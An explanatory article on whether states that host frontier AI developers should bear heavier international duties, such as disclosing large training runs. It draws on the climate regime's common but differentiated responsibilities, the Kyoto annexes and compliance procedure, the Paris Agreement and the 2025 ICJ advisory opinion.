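# Differentiated international obligations for states developing frontier AI

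## What are differentiated obligations, and why are they discussed for frontier AI?

A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, but the risks reach every country. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), written by 40 experts, lists among these risks the loss of human control over autonomous systems and the use of AI in cyberattacks. It describes the global South as especially vulnerable to misuse because defences there are weaker. The government of Kenya or Peru can regulate how people use such a system at home, but it has no authority over the company that trained the system and little means of finding out what the company's own tests showed.

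Environmental treaties have long dealt with a similar imbalance through differentiated obligations, which are treaty duties whose content, timing or conditions differ between groups of parties. The climate treaties are the best-known case, and they rest on the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR). Under this principle, all states share a duty to address a common problem, but what each must do depends on its contribution to the problem and its means. Some proposals for AI are similar, with heavier duties for states where companies build the technology and some form of help for other states.

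### How a treaty duty reaches a company

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law, and a treaty obligation is something a state promises in it to do or not do. A treaty binds only the states that consent to it. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties codifies this rule, along with the duty of parties to perform their treaties in good faith. If the United States declined to join an agreement on AI, the agreement would not bind it, however many other states joined.

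Many international texts are what lawyers call soft law, which may guide states but does not bind them. Whether a text is binding affects what governments are willing to include in it. Rajamani (2026), in *Untangling the Gordian knot*, compares two texts that states negotiated in parallel in 1992. The Rio Declaration, which is soft law, refers openly to states' different contributions to environmental damage. The corresponding article of the climate convention, a binding treaty, omits that reference, which Rajamani attributes to negotiators' greater caution when drafting binding terms.

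Companies are not parties to treaties between states, so a government has to turn a treaty duty into national law before it applies to them. If states agree to notify one another whenever a company on their territory starts an unusually large AI training run, each government first needs a statute or regulation requiring companies to report such runs to a national authority. The government then passes on whatever the treaty specifies. If a company fails to report, the authority can fine it, but the other parties to the treaty can complain only to the state.

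Such an arrangement cannot work where a government lacks the power to compel the company, or does not want that power. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a US executive order of June 2026 that sets up a framework under which developers can give the federal government up to 30 days' access to certain frontier models before release. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance. An American treaty duty to report on such models would need a firmer basis in national law than this order provides.

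### Three ways of dividing a duty

International law starts from the formal equality of states, so a duty that differs between them needs some justification. Environmental law professor Cullet sees differential treatment as a way to rebalance the most visible inequalities between states that are formally equal but very unequal in size, power and resources. The usual classification comes from Lavanya Rajamani, whose book *Differential Treatment in International Environmental Law* (2006) deals with norms that treat some states more favourably than others. In slides of the same title for climate negotiators in Bonn, Rajamani (2013) located the difference in a treaty's central obligations, in their implementation, or in assistance.

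When the central obligations differ, some parties have a duty that others do not have at all, such as meeting an emissions target by a deadline. Income tax works this way in countries where people who earn less than a set allowance pay nothing.

Under differentiated implementation, all parties have the same duty, but how soon or how strictly they must carry it out varies. Rajamani's examples include delayed schedules for compliance or reporting, later base years and a softer response to parties that fall short. Similarly, a school might give a pupil with dyslexia extra time for the same exam.

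Assistance helps some parties meet a duty, through money, technology or training, without changing the duty itself. For example, a city might require every homeowner to replace lead pipes while paying for the work in poorer households.

Rajamani's slides also list legal form, where an obligation binds some parties and is voluntary or absent for others. This overlaps with the division of central obligations, since a duty that is optional for some parties legally binds only the rest.

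Rajamani argues for differentiation partly on the principle that states should do more about a harm if they contributed more to it or have more capacity to deal with it. Her practical reason is that a treaty is more effective when every state joins, and more states will join if the duties suit their circumstances. She concedes that this can backfire, because states that receive no favourable treatment may become disenchanted and not join. This risk is acute for AI, because those are the states whose participation the treaty would need most.

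### Frontier AI and where companies build it

Frontier AI means general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. What counts as frontier changes as the technology improves, which makes the definition awkward to write into law, so regulators have looked for something measurable, usually training compute. This is the amount of calculation used to make a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. It can be roughly estimated by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed achieved in practice, and the length of the run. In a hypothetical run, 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, working at 40 per cent of capacity for 60 days would perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

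That model would exceed the European Union AI Act's compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, above which the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026) proposes a higher threshold for a binding international agreement, between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP, together with a test of demonstrated capability. It also calls for periodic reviews of the threshold, because compute becomes a poorer guide to capability as algorithms grow more efficient.

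Outsiders can often estimate how much compute a developer used, even when the developer keeps it secret. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) relies on estimates from Epoch AI, a research institute that calculates compute from the hardware and how the developer used it, or from the model's architecture and training data. When Epoch can do neither, it compares the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose compute it knows. This last method is the weakest, and it matters more as developers publish less.

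The available figures for 2025 put most of the computing power, and most of the models, in two countries.

| Measure, 2025 | United States | China | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters (United Nations panel) | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| Notable AI models (United Nations panel) | 59 | 35 | 13 |
| Notable AI models (Stanford HAI) | 50 | 30 | South Korea 5; Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom 1 each |

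The panel's model counts are higher than Stanford HAI's, which come from a snapshot of Epoch's database taken on 12 February 2026. A later snapshot might explain the difference, because Epoch keeps adding models, including old ones. Both counts include only models that Epoch's staff selected by hand, and a model whose authors work in two countries can count towards both countries' totals. "Notable" is also a looser category than "frontier", because a model can qualify through heavy citation or historical significance. Concentration at the very top is probably greater than the table suggests, since the panel judges that American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. The compute shares cover only publicly known clusters and count machines by location, which may not be the country where their owner is based.

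In the leading countries, companies develop most frontier AI. Stanford HAI attributes 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 to industry and one to academia, with OpenAI (19), Google (12) and Alibaba (11) producing the most. Private firms therefore largely decide which safeguards to use and when to release a model.

A frontier state is a state under whose jurisdiction developers build frontier AI. The United States and China are the clear cases, and a handful of others might qualify under a generous definition. Counting models, however, misses the influence that states can have through the chip supply chain. The United Nations panel notes that single suppliers hold 80 per cent or more of the world market at several steps in the production of advanced chips. These suppliers include the Dutch company ASML, which makes the lithography machines, and TSMC in Taiwan, which makes the chips.

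### The states outside the agreements

Most countries have no frontier developer and, until recently, had little part in international discussions of AI. The standard figures come from *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of an expert body that advised the UN Secretary-General. It counts how many of the 193 UN member states had joined seven prominent AI initiatives from outside the UN system. Seven states had joined all of them (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States), and 118 had joined none. The 118 included 48 of the 54 states in the African group and 44 of the 54 in the Asia-Pacific group, but none of the 29 in the group of Western European and other states.

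The sample explains part of this result. It consisted of the AI principles of the OECD and the G20, the drafting group for the Council of Europe's AI convention, a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI, a statement by G7 ministers, and the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul summits. Several of these come from groups with limited membership. The advisory body left out three UN texts, UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions of 2024. Apart from the drafting group, every item was a statement of principles or intentions, so even the seven states involved in all of them had taken on few binding duties.

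The figure of 118 countries is best read as a description of September 2024, and no recount on the same basis seems to exist. The United Nations panel repeated it in July 2026, crediting the UN's trade and development body, and Stauffacher still uses it. Since 2024, however, countries have signed new agreements. *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reports that 91 signatories had endorsed the text of India's AI summit by late February 2026. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) reports that 29 countries, ten of them African, signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organisation in July. China had proposed the organisation. Only six African states had joined anything in the 2024 sample, so at least four of the ten must be among the 118, and a count that included the new organisation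 would be lower.

Attendance has also improved. Tanner and colleagues describe the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, as the first international AI forum to include all 193 UN members. In the written consultations beforehand, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other participants put safety first. However, the process the forum launched cannot impose binding constraints on the United States or China, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026). In September, 21 countries called for stronger oversight of the most powerful AI systems, but neither the United States nor China was among them, as The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) reported.

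Governments that lack frontier AI worry about the rules as well as the risks. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that at the General Assembly that month, Türkiye called for a UN convention on AI, while Pakistan supported slower frontier development but warned that pacing "must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Stauffacher designed his proposal to address this suspicion. Binding duties would apply only to systems above his threshold, whoever built them, and the same agreement would give other countries access to computing power and open models. In Rajamani's terms, the proposal combines unequal central obligations with assistance, although the duties would fall on frontier states only because the systems are there.

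### Disclosure and limits on development

Calls to pace AI concern limits, which forbid or delay development. Disclosure means giving specified information about AI development to a named recipient, which may be another government, an international body or the public. For example, a government could disclose training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, or it could accept a limit by promising not to permit them. States could agree to disclosure without agreeing to limits, but limits would mean little unless the parties had some way of learning what the others were doing. The differentiated obligations discussed here therefore mainly concern which states must disclose information, what they must disclose and who must receive it.

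According to the United Nations panel, government experts currently see mostly the test data that developers choose to share, although some laws require disclosure. Stanford HAI found that developers had released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had stopped publishing parameter counts and training data sizes for several of their largest systems. A government may therefore lack information about its own companies' systems that it could otherwise share with other governments.

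All the forms of differentiation could apply to disclosure. Frontier states alone might have to report large training runs. Every state might have to report serious AI incidents, but those that still need an authority to collect the reports could start later. A common fund might pay for technical staff in countries that receive test results but cannot interpret them. The United Nations panel concludes that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models.

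This is also why "states developing AI" must not be confused with "developing countries". The climate treaties use "developed" and "developing" to describe a country's general economic position, while a frontier state is one that hosts frontier developers, whatever its income. China is a frontier state but has kept developing-country status in the climate talks, where, as Rajamani recounts, it argued that the wording of the Paris Agreement left the old division between developed and developing countries intact. Most rich countries are classed as developed but host no frontier developers. An AI treaty that copied the 1992 climate convention's list of industrialised states would therefore place heavier duties on Austria and Belgium than on China.

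## How did the climate treaties divide duties among states?

The list that would place heavier duties on Austria than on China comes from the UN climate convention, which governments completed in May 1992 and opened for signature that June at a conference in Rio de Janeiro. At the conference they also adopted a declaration on environment and development. Both texts gave developed countries the leading role. In 1997 governments turned that role into binding emission targets for a fixed list of countries, but the United States refused to accept the targets. In 2015 governments moved to plans that each state writes for itself.

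### The wording of the principle

Rajamani traces the first statement of CBDR to Principle 7 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under Principle 7, states "have common but differentiated responsibilities" because they have contributed differently to the degradation of the global environment. Developed countries also acknowledge a responsibility of their own because of both the pressure their societies put on the environment and the technology and money they command.

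Under Article 3(1) of the United Nations' binding *Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1992), the parties should protect the climate in accordance with their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities" (CBDR-RC), and developed countries "should take the lead". The preamble states that the largest share of past and current emissions came from developed countries. But a preamble imposes no duties, and according to Rajamani the negotiators deliberately avoided linking this statement to any responsibility for the emissions.

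### Who owed what under the 1992 convention

Every party, rich or poor, must publish an inventory of its greenhouse gas emissions, run a national programme to limit them, and cooperate in research and adaptation. Article 4(1) softens these duties by letting each party take account of its own development priorities.

Article 4(2) also requires the countries in Annex I to adopt policies that limit their emissions and to report on them, with the aim of returning to 1990 levels. This aim is vague because it was a compromise. The European Community, Japan and most other countries wanted a target of 1990 levels by the end of the decade, but the United States opposed it and the target became a voluntary goal, according to a United Nations University account of the talks.

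Annex II is a shorter list of countries that must pay. The original Annex I had 36 entries (35 states and the European Economic Community), and Annex II repeated 25 of them. It left out Russia, Ukraine, Poland and eight other countries that were moving from central planning to a market economy. Article 4(6) also allowed those countries some flexibility, for example in choosing which past level of emissions to use as a reference.

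The Annex II countries must cover the "agreed full costs" that developing countries incur in reporting, and the agreed extra costs of their climate measures. Under Article 4(7), how far developing countries carry out their commitments will depend on whether developed countries deliver the money and technology. A developing country can therefore respond to a complaint about its performance by saying that the finance never arrived.

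Article 12 varied the reporting duty in a similar way. Annex I countries had six months after joining to submit a first report, with a detailed description of their policies and an estimate of the effect on emissions. Other countries had three years from when they joined or when funding became available, and needed to give only a general description of the steps they were taking or planning. The least developed countries could choose when to report. The convention thus varied the central obligations, varied the timetable and provided assistance, which are the three devices in Rajamani's classification.

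### Contribution and capacity

Governments often conflate two justifications for common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR). One is that states that contributed more to the problem should do more to fix it, just as a factory should pay to clean up the river it polluted. The other is that states with more capacity to help should do more, just as a strong swimmer has a stronger duty than a weak one to rescue a drowning stranger, even if neither pushed him in.

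Dividing duties by past emissions requires a start date for counting them and a reason to hold today's citizens responsible for what their great-grandparents emitted without knowing of the harm. Dividing duties by capacity avoids the question of blame, but it would place duties on a country that grew rich with low emissions and excuse a poor country that pollutes heavily.

For most countries, the arguments from past emissions and from wealth lead to the same result. Developed countries produced 57 per cent of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry between 1850 and 2019, while three developing regions together produced 28 per cent and the least developed countries 0.4 per cent. Rajamani quotes these figures from the International Court of Justice, which took them from the UN's climate science panel. National income per person also varies widely, from $69,117 in Iceland to $688 in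 South Sudan.

Dividing duties by contribution can give a different result from dividing them by capacity. Ukraine was a centre of Soviet coal and steel production and has emitted far more over its history than Singapore, so it would have the heavier duty if contribution decided. Singapore would have the heavier duty if capacity decided, because its output per person in 2024 was about $90,000, compared with about $5,400 in Ukraine, according to the World Bank. The 1992 lists put Ukraine in Annex I, among the countries that had to limit their emissions, but not in Annex II, so it did not have to pay. Singapore is on neither list.

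### From the Berlin Mandate to Kyoto's targets

At the first annual Conference of the Parties (COP), in Berlin in 1995, the parties to the convention opened negotiations on stronger commitments for Annex I countries. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on UN talks, the decision, known as the Berlin Mandate, called for numerical limits on emissions by dates such as 2005, 2010 and 2020, and ruled out new commitments for countries outside Annex I. Developing countries had argued both that historical responsibility lay with the Annex I countries and that they themselves had less money to pay for reductions and had to put development and poverty reduction first, according to India Water Portal's *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change COP-1*.

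Annex B of the *Kyoto Protocol* (1997) sets an emissions limit for each listed party as a percentage of its emissions in a base year, usually 1990. The limit was 92 per cent for most European countries, a cut of 8 per cent; 94 for Canada and Japan; 100 for New Zealand; 108 for Australia; and 110 for Iceland. The United States had a target of a 7 per cent cut, while Russia and Ukraine had only to stay at their 1990 level, according to the UNFCCC secretariat's summary, *Targets for the first commitment period*.

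The percentage determined a party's "assigned amount", the total it could emit over the five years from 2008 to 2012. A country that emitted 100 million tonnes in its base year and had a target of 92 per cent could emit 460 million tonnes over the period. With Australia's target of 108 per cent, the same country could have emitted 540 million. Article 3 of the *Kyoto Protocol* set a collective aim for Annex I parties of reducing emissions to at least 5 per cent below 1990 levels.

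Governments bargained over the Kyoto Protocol's emissions targets rather than deriving them from a formula, and some targets required little effort. Heavy industry in Russia and Ukraine had collapsed after 1990, so both countries were already far below their limits when they agreed to them. The European Union's 15 members pooled their targets and divided the total again among themselves, partly by income. Germany had to cut its emissions by 21 per cent, while Portugal could increase its emissions by 27 per cent.

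### Why the United States accepted the convention and refused Kyoto

The United States accepted a narrow reading of the principle in 1992. Rajamani recounts that during the negotiations over Article 3, American officials proposed amendments to make the principle a guide for readers and confine it to the convention, to prevent it from becoming a general rule of international law. In Rio, the US delegation also recorded its interpretation of Principle 7. It accepted that developed countries had a special leadership role because of their industrial development, wealth and technical expertise, but rejected any reading that implied international obligations or liabilities for the United States or reduced the responsibilities of developing countries.

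The United States thus accepted capacity as a reason for states to lead but denied that contributing to climate change created a legal duty. One likely motive was to avoid claims for compensation, which a duty based on past harm invites and a duty based on wealth does not. The convention required little of the United States because its emission goal was voluntary, and the Senate approved the convention in October 1992.

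The Kyoto negotiations risked turning developed countries' leadership on climate into binding emission limits for them alone. On 25 July 1997, less than five months before the Kyoto conference ended, the US Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. The Byrd-Hagel resolution advised against signing any agreement that set new emission limits for Annex I countries unless it also set "new specific scheduled commitments" for developing countries in the same period. It also opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy.

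The senators objected mainly because they feared that American firms would lose jobs and trade to competitors in countries without limits, and because they thought the agreement would fail to control global emissions. They expected developing countries to emit more than the United States and other industrialised countries as early as 2015. The resolution did not demand equal cuts, so a much gentler limit for China could have met its wording. But the Berlin Mandate had already excluded any new limit for China, so the Kyoto negotiators could not satisfy the Senate without reopening the terms on which developing countries had agreed to negotiate.

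The Byrd-Hagel resolution had no legal force, but a treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate to be ratified. The Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1998 but never submitted it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. The protocol took effect without the United States, then the largest emitter.

Other countries with targets later withdrew or declined to renew them. The 2012 *Doha amendment to the Kyoto Protocol* set targets for a second period, from 2013 to 2020. According to its notes, Canada's withdrawal took effect in December 2012, and Japan had announced in 2010 that it would accept no obligation for the second period. New Zealand stayed in the protocol but set its next target under the convention instead. The International Court of Justice noted that the protocol remains in force, although the parties have agreed on no targets for the years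 after 2020.

### How the lists aged

The annexes reflected the world economy of around 1990, and the convention made them hard to change. Article 4(2)(f) scheduled a review of the lists by the end of 1998, but any amendment needed "the approval of the Party concerned". A country outside Annex I could therefore stay outside it indefinitely, however rich it became.

Few countries have moved into or out of the annexes. The *List of Annex B Countries, Kyoto Protocol* records that an amendment that took effect in August 1998 added several European countries to Annex I, mostly successor states of Czechoslovakia and Yugoslavia. Malta and Cyprus followed after they joined the European Union. Turkey was originally in both Annex I and Annex II, and spent years asking for relief before the parties removed it from Annex II. Singapore, South Korea and the Gulf states remain outside Annex I.

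The lists now match both justifications poorly, according to emission estimates from the Global Carbon Project, a research network, and income figures from the World Bank. The emission estimates cover carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry. The income figures are gross domestic product (GDP) per person in dollars, not adjusted for inflation, so comparisons are fair only between countries in the same year.

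| Country (original list) | Emissions 1990, billion tonnes | Emissions 2024, billion tonnes | Income 1990 | Income 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (Annexes I and II) | 5.1 | 4.9 | about $24,000 | about $85,000 |
| Ukraine (Annex I) | 0.7 | 0.1 | about $1,600 | about $5,400 |
| China (neither) | 2.5 | 12 | about $300 | about $13,000 |
| South Korea (neither) | 0.25 | 0.6 | about $6,600 | about $36,000 |
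| India (neither) | 0.6 | 3.2 | about $400 | about $2,700 |

In 1990 China emitted half as much as the United States and had little more than 1 per cent of its income per person. By 2024 China emitted more than twice as much as the United States, and its income per person was more than double that of Ukraine, which was in the group with heavier duties. Ukraine's income also reflects the Soviet collapse and the war with Russia. But South Korea was already richer than Ukraine in 1990, so the lists matched some states' capacity poorly from the start.

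India's position explains why many governments still defend the old division. It is the world's third-largest polluter and fifth-largest economy (Dinakar, 2025, *Kicking climate can down the road amid fears of another weak summit*). But its people emit about 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide each, against about 14 in the United States, and their average income is about 3 per cent of the American figure. "Developing country" covers both India and South Korea, and a rule that suits one will be too harsh or too lenient for the other. A fixed list of frontier states would have the same problem, probably sooner, because the leaders in AI can change within a few years.

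### What Paris changed

The UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement* (2015) contains no lists of countries. Under Article 4(2), every party must prepare and communicate a nationally determined contribution (NDC), the climate plan it sets for itself, and must take domestic measures aimed at achieving it. A new plan is due every five years. The agreement does not oblige a party to achieve its plan. If a government pledges a 40 per cent cut, tries seriously and achieves 30, the shortfall alone does not breach the treaty, but failing to submit a plan does. Lawyers call such duties obligations of conduct, and Rajamani uses the term for the agreement's duties on emissions in *Ambition and Differentiation in the 2015 Paris Agreement* (2016).

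Article 2(2) of the Paris Agreement keeps the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities (CBDR-RC), but adds the phrase "in the light of different national circumstances". Under Article 4(3), each national climate plan "will represent a progression" beyond the last and reflect the party's highest possible ambition, its responsibilities and its capabilities. Each government judges its own fair share. This brought almost every state into the agreement, but governments tend to be lenient when they assess themselves. According to Vasilopoulos, in *COP31 Ends Without Climate Agreement as Divisions Deepen Over Fossil Fuels* (2026), the UN Environment Programme has warned that current policies put the world on course for 2.8°C of warming this century, while the agreement's limit is well below 2°C.

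Article 4(4) of the Paris Agreement keeps a weaker form of the old division between developed and developing countries. Developed countries "should continue taking the lead" with absolute targets, which cut the total tonnes emitted across their whole economies. The agreement encourages developing countries to move towards such targets over time, but they can choose other kinds in the meantime. In 2022, for example, India promised to cut its emissions per unit of economic output by 45 per cent between 2005 and 2030. If output doubled over that period, India could meet this target even if its emissions rose by 10 per cent (2 × 0.55 = 1.1).

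The word "should" in Article 4(4) was a late change. The final draft had "shall", which would have made absolute targets a legal duty for developed countries alone, and the American delegation objected in the last hours of the conference. A binding target might have required a vote in the US Senate, which had passed the Byrd-Hagel resolution. The secretariat read out the change to "should" as a technical correction, and the conference adopted the agreement minutes later.

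The Paris Agreement divides duties most firmly in finance. Under Article 9(1), developed countries "shall provide financial resources" to developing countries, while Article 9(2) encourages others to contribute. The agreement does not define either group, but it describes the duty as a continuation of existing obligations under the convention, which points to the countries listed in the convention's Annex II. China and Saudi Arabia are not on that list, so their contributions are voluntary. Reporting duties are more uniform. All parties must now submit emission inventories and track their progress, with flexibility for developing countries that lack the capacity. However, only developed countries must report on the finance they provide; other donors "should" do so.

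### What the International Court of Justice decided

In 2023 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice what international law requires of states on climate change. The Court, the UN's main judicial body, replied on 23 July 2025 with a unanimous advisory opinion. Advisory opinions do not bind states, but courts and governments treat them as authoritative statements of the law.

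The Court settled the old argument over contribution in favour of the developing countries. It held that the principle reflects the need to share burdens fairly, taking into account states' "historical and current contributions to cumulative GHG emissions" as well as their present capabilities and national circumstances. Rajamani welcomes this as a decisive step but finds little support for it in the treaty texts. Neither the Kyoto Protocol nor the Paris Agreement mentions historical responsibility. The phrase appears once in the parties' decisions, in the preamble to a 2010 text that the Mexican presidency of the talks drafted and offered on a take-it-or-leave-it basis. The Court did not cite that passage, and a government that opposes historical responsibility could reasonably object that the judges read into the principle an idea that negotiators had kept out of the treaties.

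The Court was less clear about the principle's legal force. It called CBDR a manifestation of equity and a guide to interpreting other rules, but held that it "does not establish new obligations". Vice-President Sebutinde argued separately that the principle should have created additional obligations for developed countries. Judge Xue called it a general principle that applies directly as law, though Rajamani finds no legal reasoning behind that claim.

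The Paris Agreement added a phrase about national circumstances to the principle. The Court held that this phrase leaves the principle's core intact but recognises that a state's status as developed or developing "is not static" and depends on its current circumstances (quoted in *Dynamic differentiation and common but differentiated responsibilities under the Paris Agreement*). Foster, in a commentary for the University of Auckland, infers that countries lie on a spectrum rather than in two camps, and that a particular state's obligations can increase.

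The opinion does not reclassify any state. The Court declined to assess the responsibility of individual states, and the Paris Agreement has no procedure for moving a country from one group to the other. Rajamani doubts that the existing climate institutions can apply the Court's standard. The opinion's most likely effect is on the standard of conduct. According to a summary by the American Society of International Law, the Court held that parties must use due diligence in taking measures in accordance with CBDR-RC. Due diligence means taking the steps reasonably expected of a state, so a country that grows richer could owe more even if it keeps the label "developing".

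### The dispute at COP31

The argument continued at COP31 in Antalya, Türkiye, which ended on 22 November 2026 without an overarching agreement. *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (Mail & Guardian, 2026) reported that the proposed text, the Antalya Pact, has no standing because the parties did not reach consensus. Vasilopoulos describes this as the first such outcome since Copenhagen in 2009.

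The immediate dispute was over fossil fuels. The European Union, the United Kingdom, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others rejected a draft that did not mention them, while Russia and a group of 22 Arab countries led by Saudi Arabia were the main opponents of any explicit reference to phasing them out. The Saudi negotiator appealed to past contribution, arguing that Arab nations had produced less than 2 per cent of historical emissions and that wealthy industrialised countries should bear the primary responsibility. A test based on capacity would assign more responsibility to the richest Gulf states, whose incomes match or exceed those of many European countries. The United States, the largest historical emitter, was absent for the second year running after President Trump began its withdrawal from the Paris Agreement in 2025.

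Accounts of the final hours differ. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock* (2026), sources in the conference presidency told the Turkish press that Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference to fossil fuels based on earlier decisions, and that the EU then objected to provisions on trade. The EU said its reason was the treatment of fossil fuels. The presidency wrote the failed draft, so its account is not neutral.

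Finance split the parties along the older line between developed and developing countries. Developing countries wanted a two-year programme of work centred on Article 9(1), the duty of developed countries to pay. They got a programme for 2027–2028 on all of Article 9, which includes that duty. Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026) reported that the Centre for Science and Environment, a Delhi think tank, called the result largely procedural. India's minister Bhupendra Yadav claimed credit for a draft that recalled Article 9(1) and made CBDR-RC central to implementation. But that draft had no formal standing and attached no new commitments to the article, according to The New Indian Express's *COP-out* (2026), and negotiators had dropped a proposed figure of $120 billion for adaptation.

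African countries faced a more basic problem. At COP30, governments promised to triple adaptation finance by 2035, but in Antalya they could not agree on the baseline amount to triple. The promise still stands, but nobody can yet calculate how much money it requires.

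## How were the climate duties monitored and enforced?

The Kyoto Protocol's targets were easier to check than the promise on adaptation finance, because each was a number of tonnes of emissions over a fixed period. A committee could penalise a party that exceeded its target. The Paris Agreement has neither binding emissions targets nor penalties, and its committee mainly checks whether governments submit their plans and reports.

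### One national report under Kyoto

Every year by 15 April, each Annex I party had to send the UN climate secretariat an inventory of its greenhouse gas emissions. Governments calculate most of an inventory, rather than measuring gases directly, by multiplying an activity, such as tonnes of coal burned, by an emission factor, the amount of gas each unit releases. If power stations burn 10 million tonnes of coal and each tonne releases 2.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the entry is 24 million tonnes. A mistake in either number carries through to the total, so the Protocol required each party to maintain a "national system", meaning the offices, trained staff and procedures that produce the figures.

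A team of experts from other countries then reviewed the inventory. Governments nominated the experts, and the secretariat chose each team. The reviewers questioned the government and gave it a chance to correct mistakes. If it did not, they could recommend replacing a doubtful figure with a deliberately cautious estimate, so that a country could not gain from bad data. They listed any remaining problem in their report as a "question of implementation", which opened a case.

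Under the rules in UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties* (2006), reviewers could start a case without a complaint. A party could also raise a question about itself or, with supporting information, about another party. The reviewers' role mattered because governments have diplomatic reasons not to accuse one another. Reviewers started Ukraine's first case, according to IISD (2011), a research institute that reports on UN talks.

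Questions about a country's compliance with the Kyoto Protocol went to a Compliance Committee of 20 people, whom the parties elected but who served as individuals. Half sat in a facilitative branch, which gave advice and arranged help. The other half sat in an enforcement branch, whose members needed legal experience. This branch decided whether an Annex I party had exceeded its emission limit, broken its reporting duties or failed to meet the conditions for trading emission allowances. If the members of either branch could not agree, a decision needed three-quarters of the votes. In the enforcement branch, it also needed a majority both of members from Annex I parties and of members from other parties, so neither group could penalise a country over the other's opposition.

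Enforcement was also differentiated. Only Annex I parties faced penalties, and the facilitative branch had to consider the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities (CBDR-RC) when deciding how to help a country.

An ordinary case could last about 35 weeks if each step took the full time allowed:

- The branch had three weeks to dismiss trivial or unfounded questions.
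- The government had ten weeks to reply in writing or ask for a hearing, which was normally public and took place within four weeks.
- The branch had four more weeks to reach a preliminary finding.
- The government had another ten weeks to respond, and the branch then had four weeks to make its final decision.

Cases about trading rights followed a faster timetable of about 14 weeks. The branch had to give reasons and publish its final decisions. A government could appeal to the full meeting of the parties only in a case about its emission limit, and only by arguing that the procedure had been unfair. The meeting needed a three-quarters vote to override the decision, and it then had to send the matter back to the branch instead of deciding it itself.

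### The penalties and the 1.3 rule

If a party's reporting was faulty, the enforcement branch declared it non-compliant and required a plan within three months. The plan had to explain the causes of the problem and set out a remedy that would take no more than a year. This penalty was mild, but a country also needed a working national reporting system to use Kyoto's carbon markets, in which governments traded allowances and earned credits from projects abroad. A country whose system failed could therefore lose the right to trade.

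If a party exceeded its emission limit, the branch deducted 1.3 tonnes from the party's allowance for the next period for every tonne of excess, required a plan for getting back within the limit, and barred the party from selling allowances.

Suppose a country has a limit of 460 million tonnes for 2008–2012 and emits 470 million. To comply, it has until 100 days after the deadline for the final expert review to buy 10 million tonnes of allowances from countries with some to spare. Otherwise, it owes 13 million tonnes (10 × 1.3) in the next period. If its next limit were 450 million tonnes, it could emit only 437 million.

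The extra 3 million tonnes works like interest on a loan. Repaying 1.3 tonnes five years after borrowing one amounts to an annual rate of about 5.4 per cent, which a government might well accept if immediate emissions cuts would be expensive.

A larger weakness was that the deduction came out of a future allowance that did not yet exist. Each country had to agree to its next target, so a government expecting a penalty could bargain for a looser target or refuse one. The legal basis was also uncertain. Article 18 of the Protocol requires an amendment for any compliance procedure with binding consequences, but the parties adopted this one by an ordinary decision.

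### What the enforcement branch decided

The UNFCCC lists twelve enforcement cases involving eleven parties. The table shows the first case for each of six countries that the enforcement branch found non-compliant between 2008 and 2011.

| Party | Subject of the case | Found non-compliant | Trading rights restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | National system | April 2008 | November 2008 |
| Croatia | Calculation of its emission limit | November 2009 | February 2012 |
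| Bulgaria | National system | June 2010 | February 2011 |
| Romania | National system | August 2011 | July 2012 |
| Ukraine | National system | October 2011 | March 2012 |
| Lithuania | National system | December 2011 | October 2012 |

Five of the six cases were about the quality of reporting and one was about how to calculate a limit; none was about emitting too much. In Greece's case, reviewers doubted that the government could keep its arrangements running, that its staff had the technical skills and that it could produce figures on time, according to the Climate Litigation Database maintained by Columbia University's Sabin Center. Greece submitted revised reports and plans in July and October 2008, and the branch restored Greece's trading rights in November. Romania's case also arose from an annual inventory, according to the database's *Non-compliance Procedure of Romania under the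 Kyoto Protocol*.

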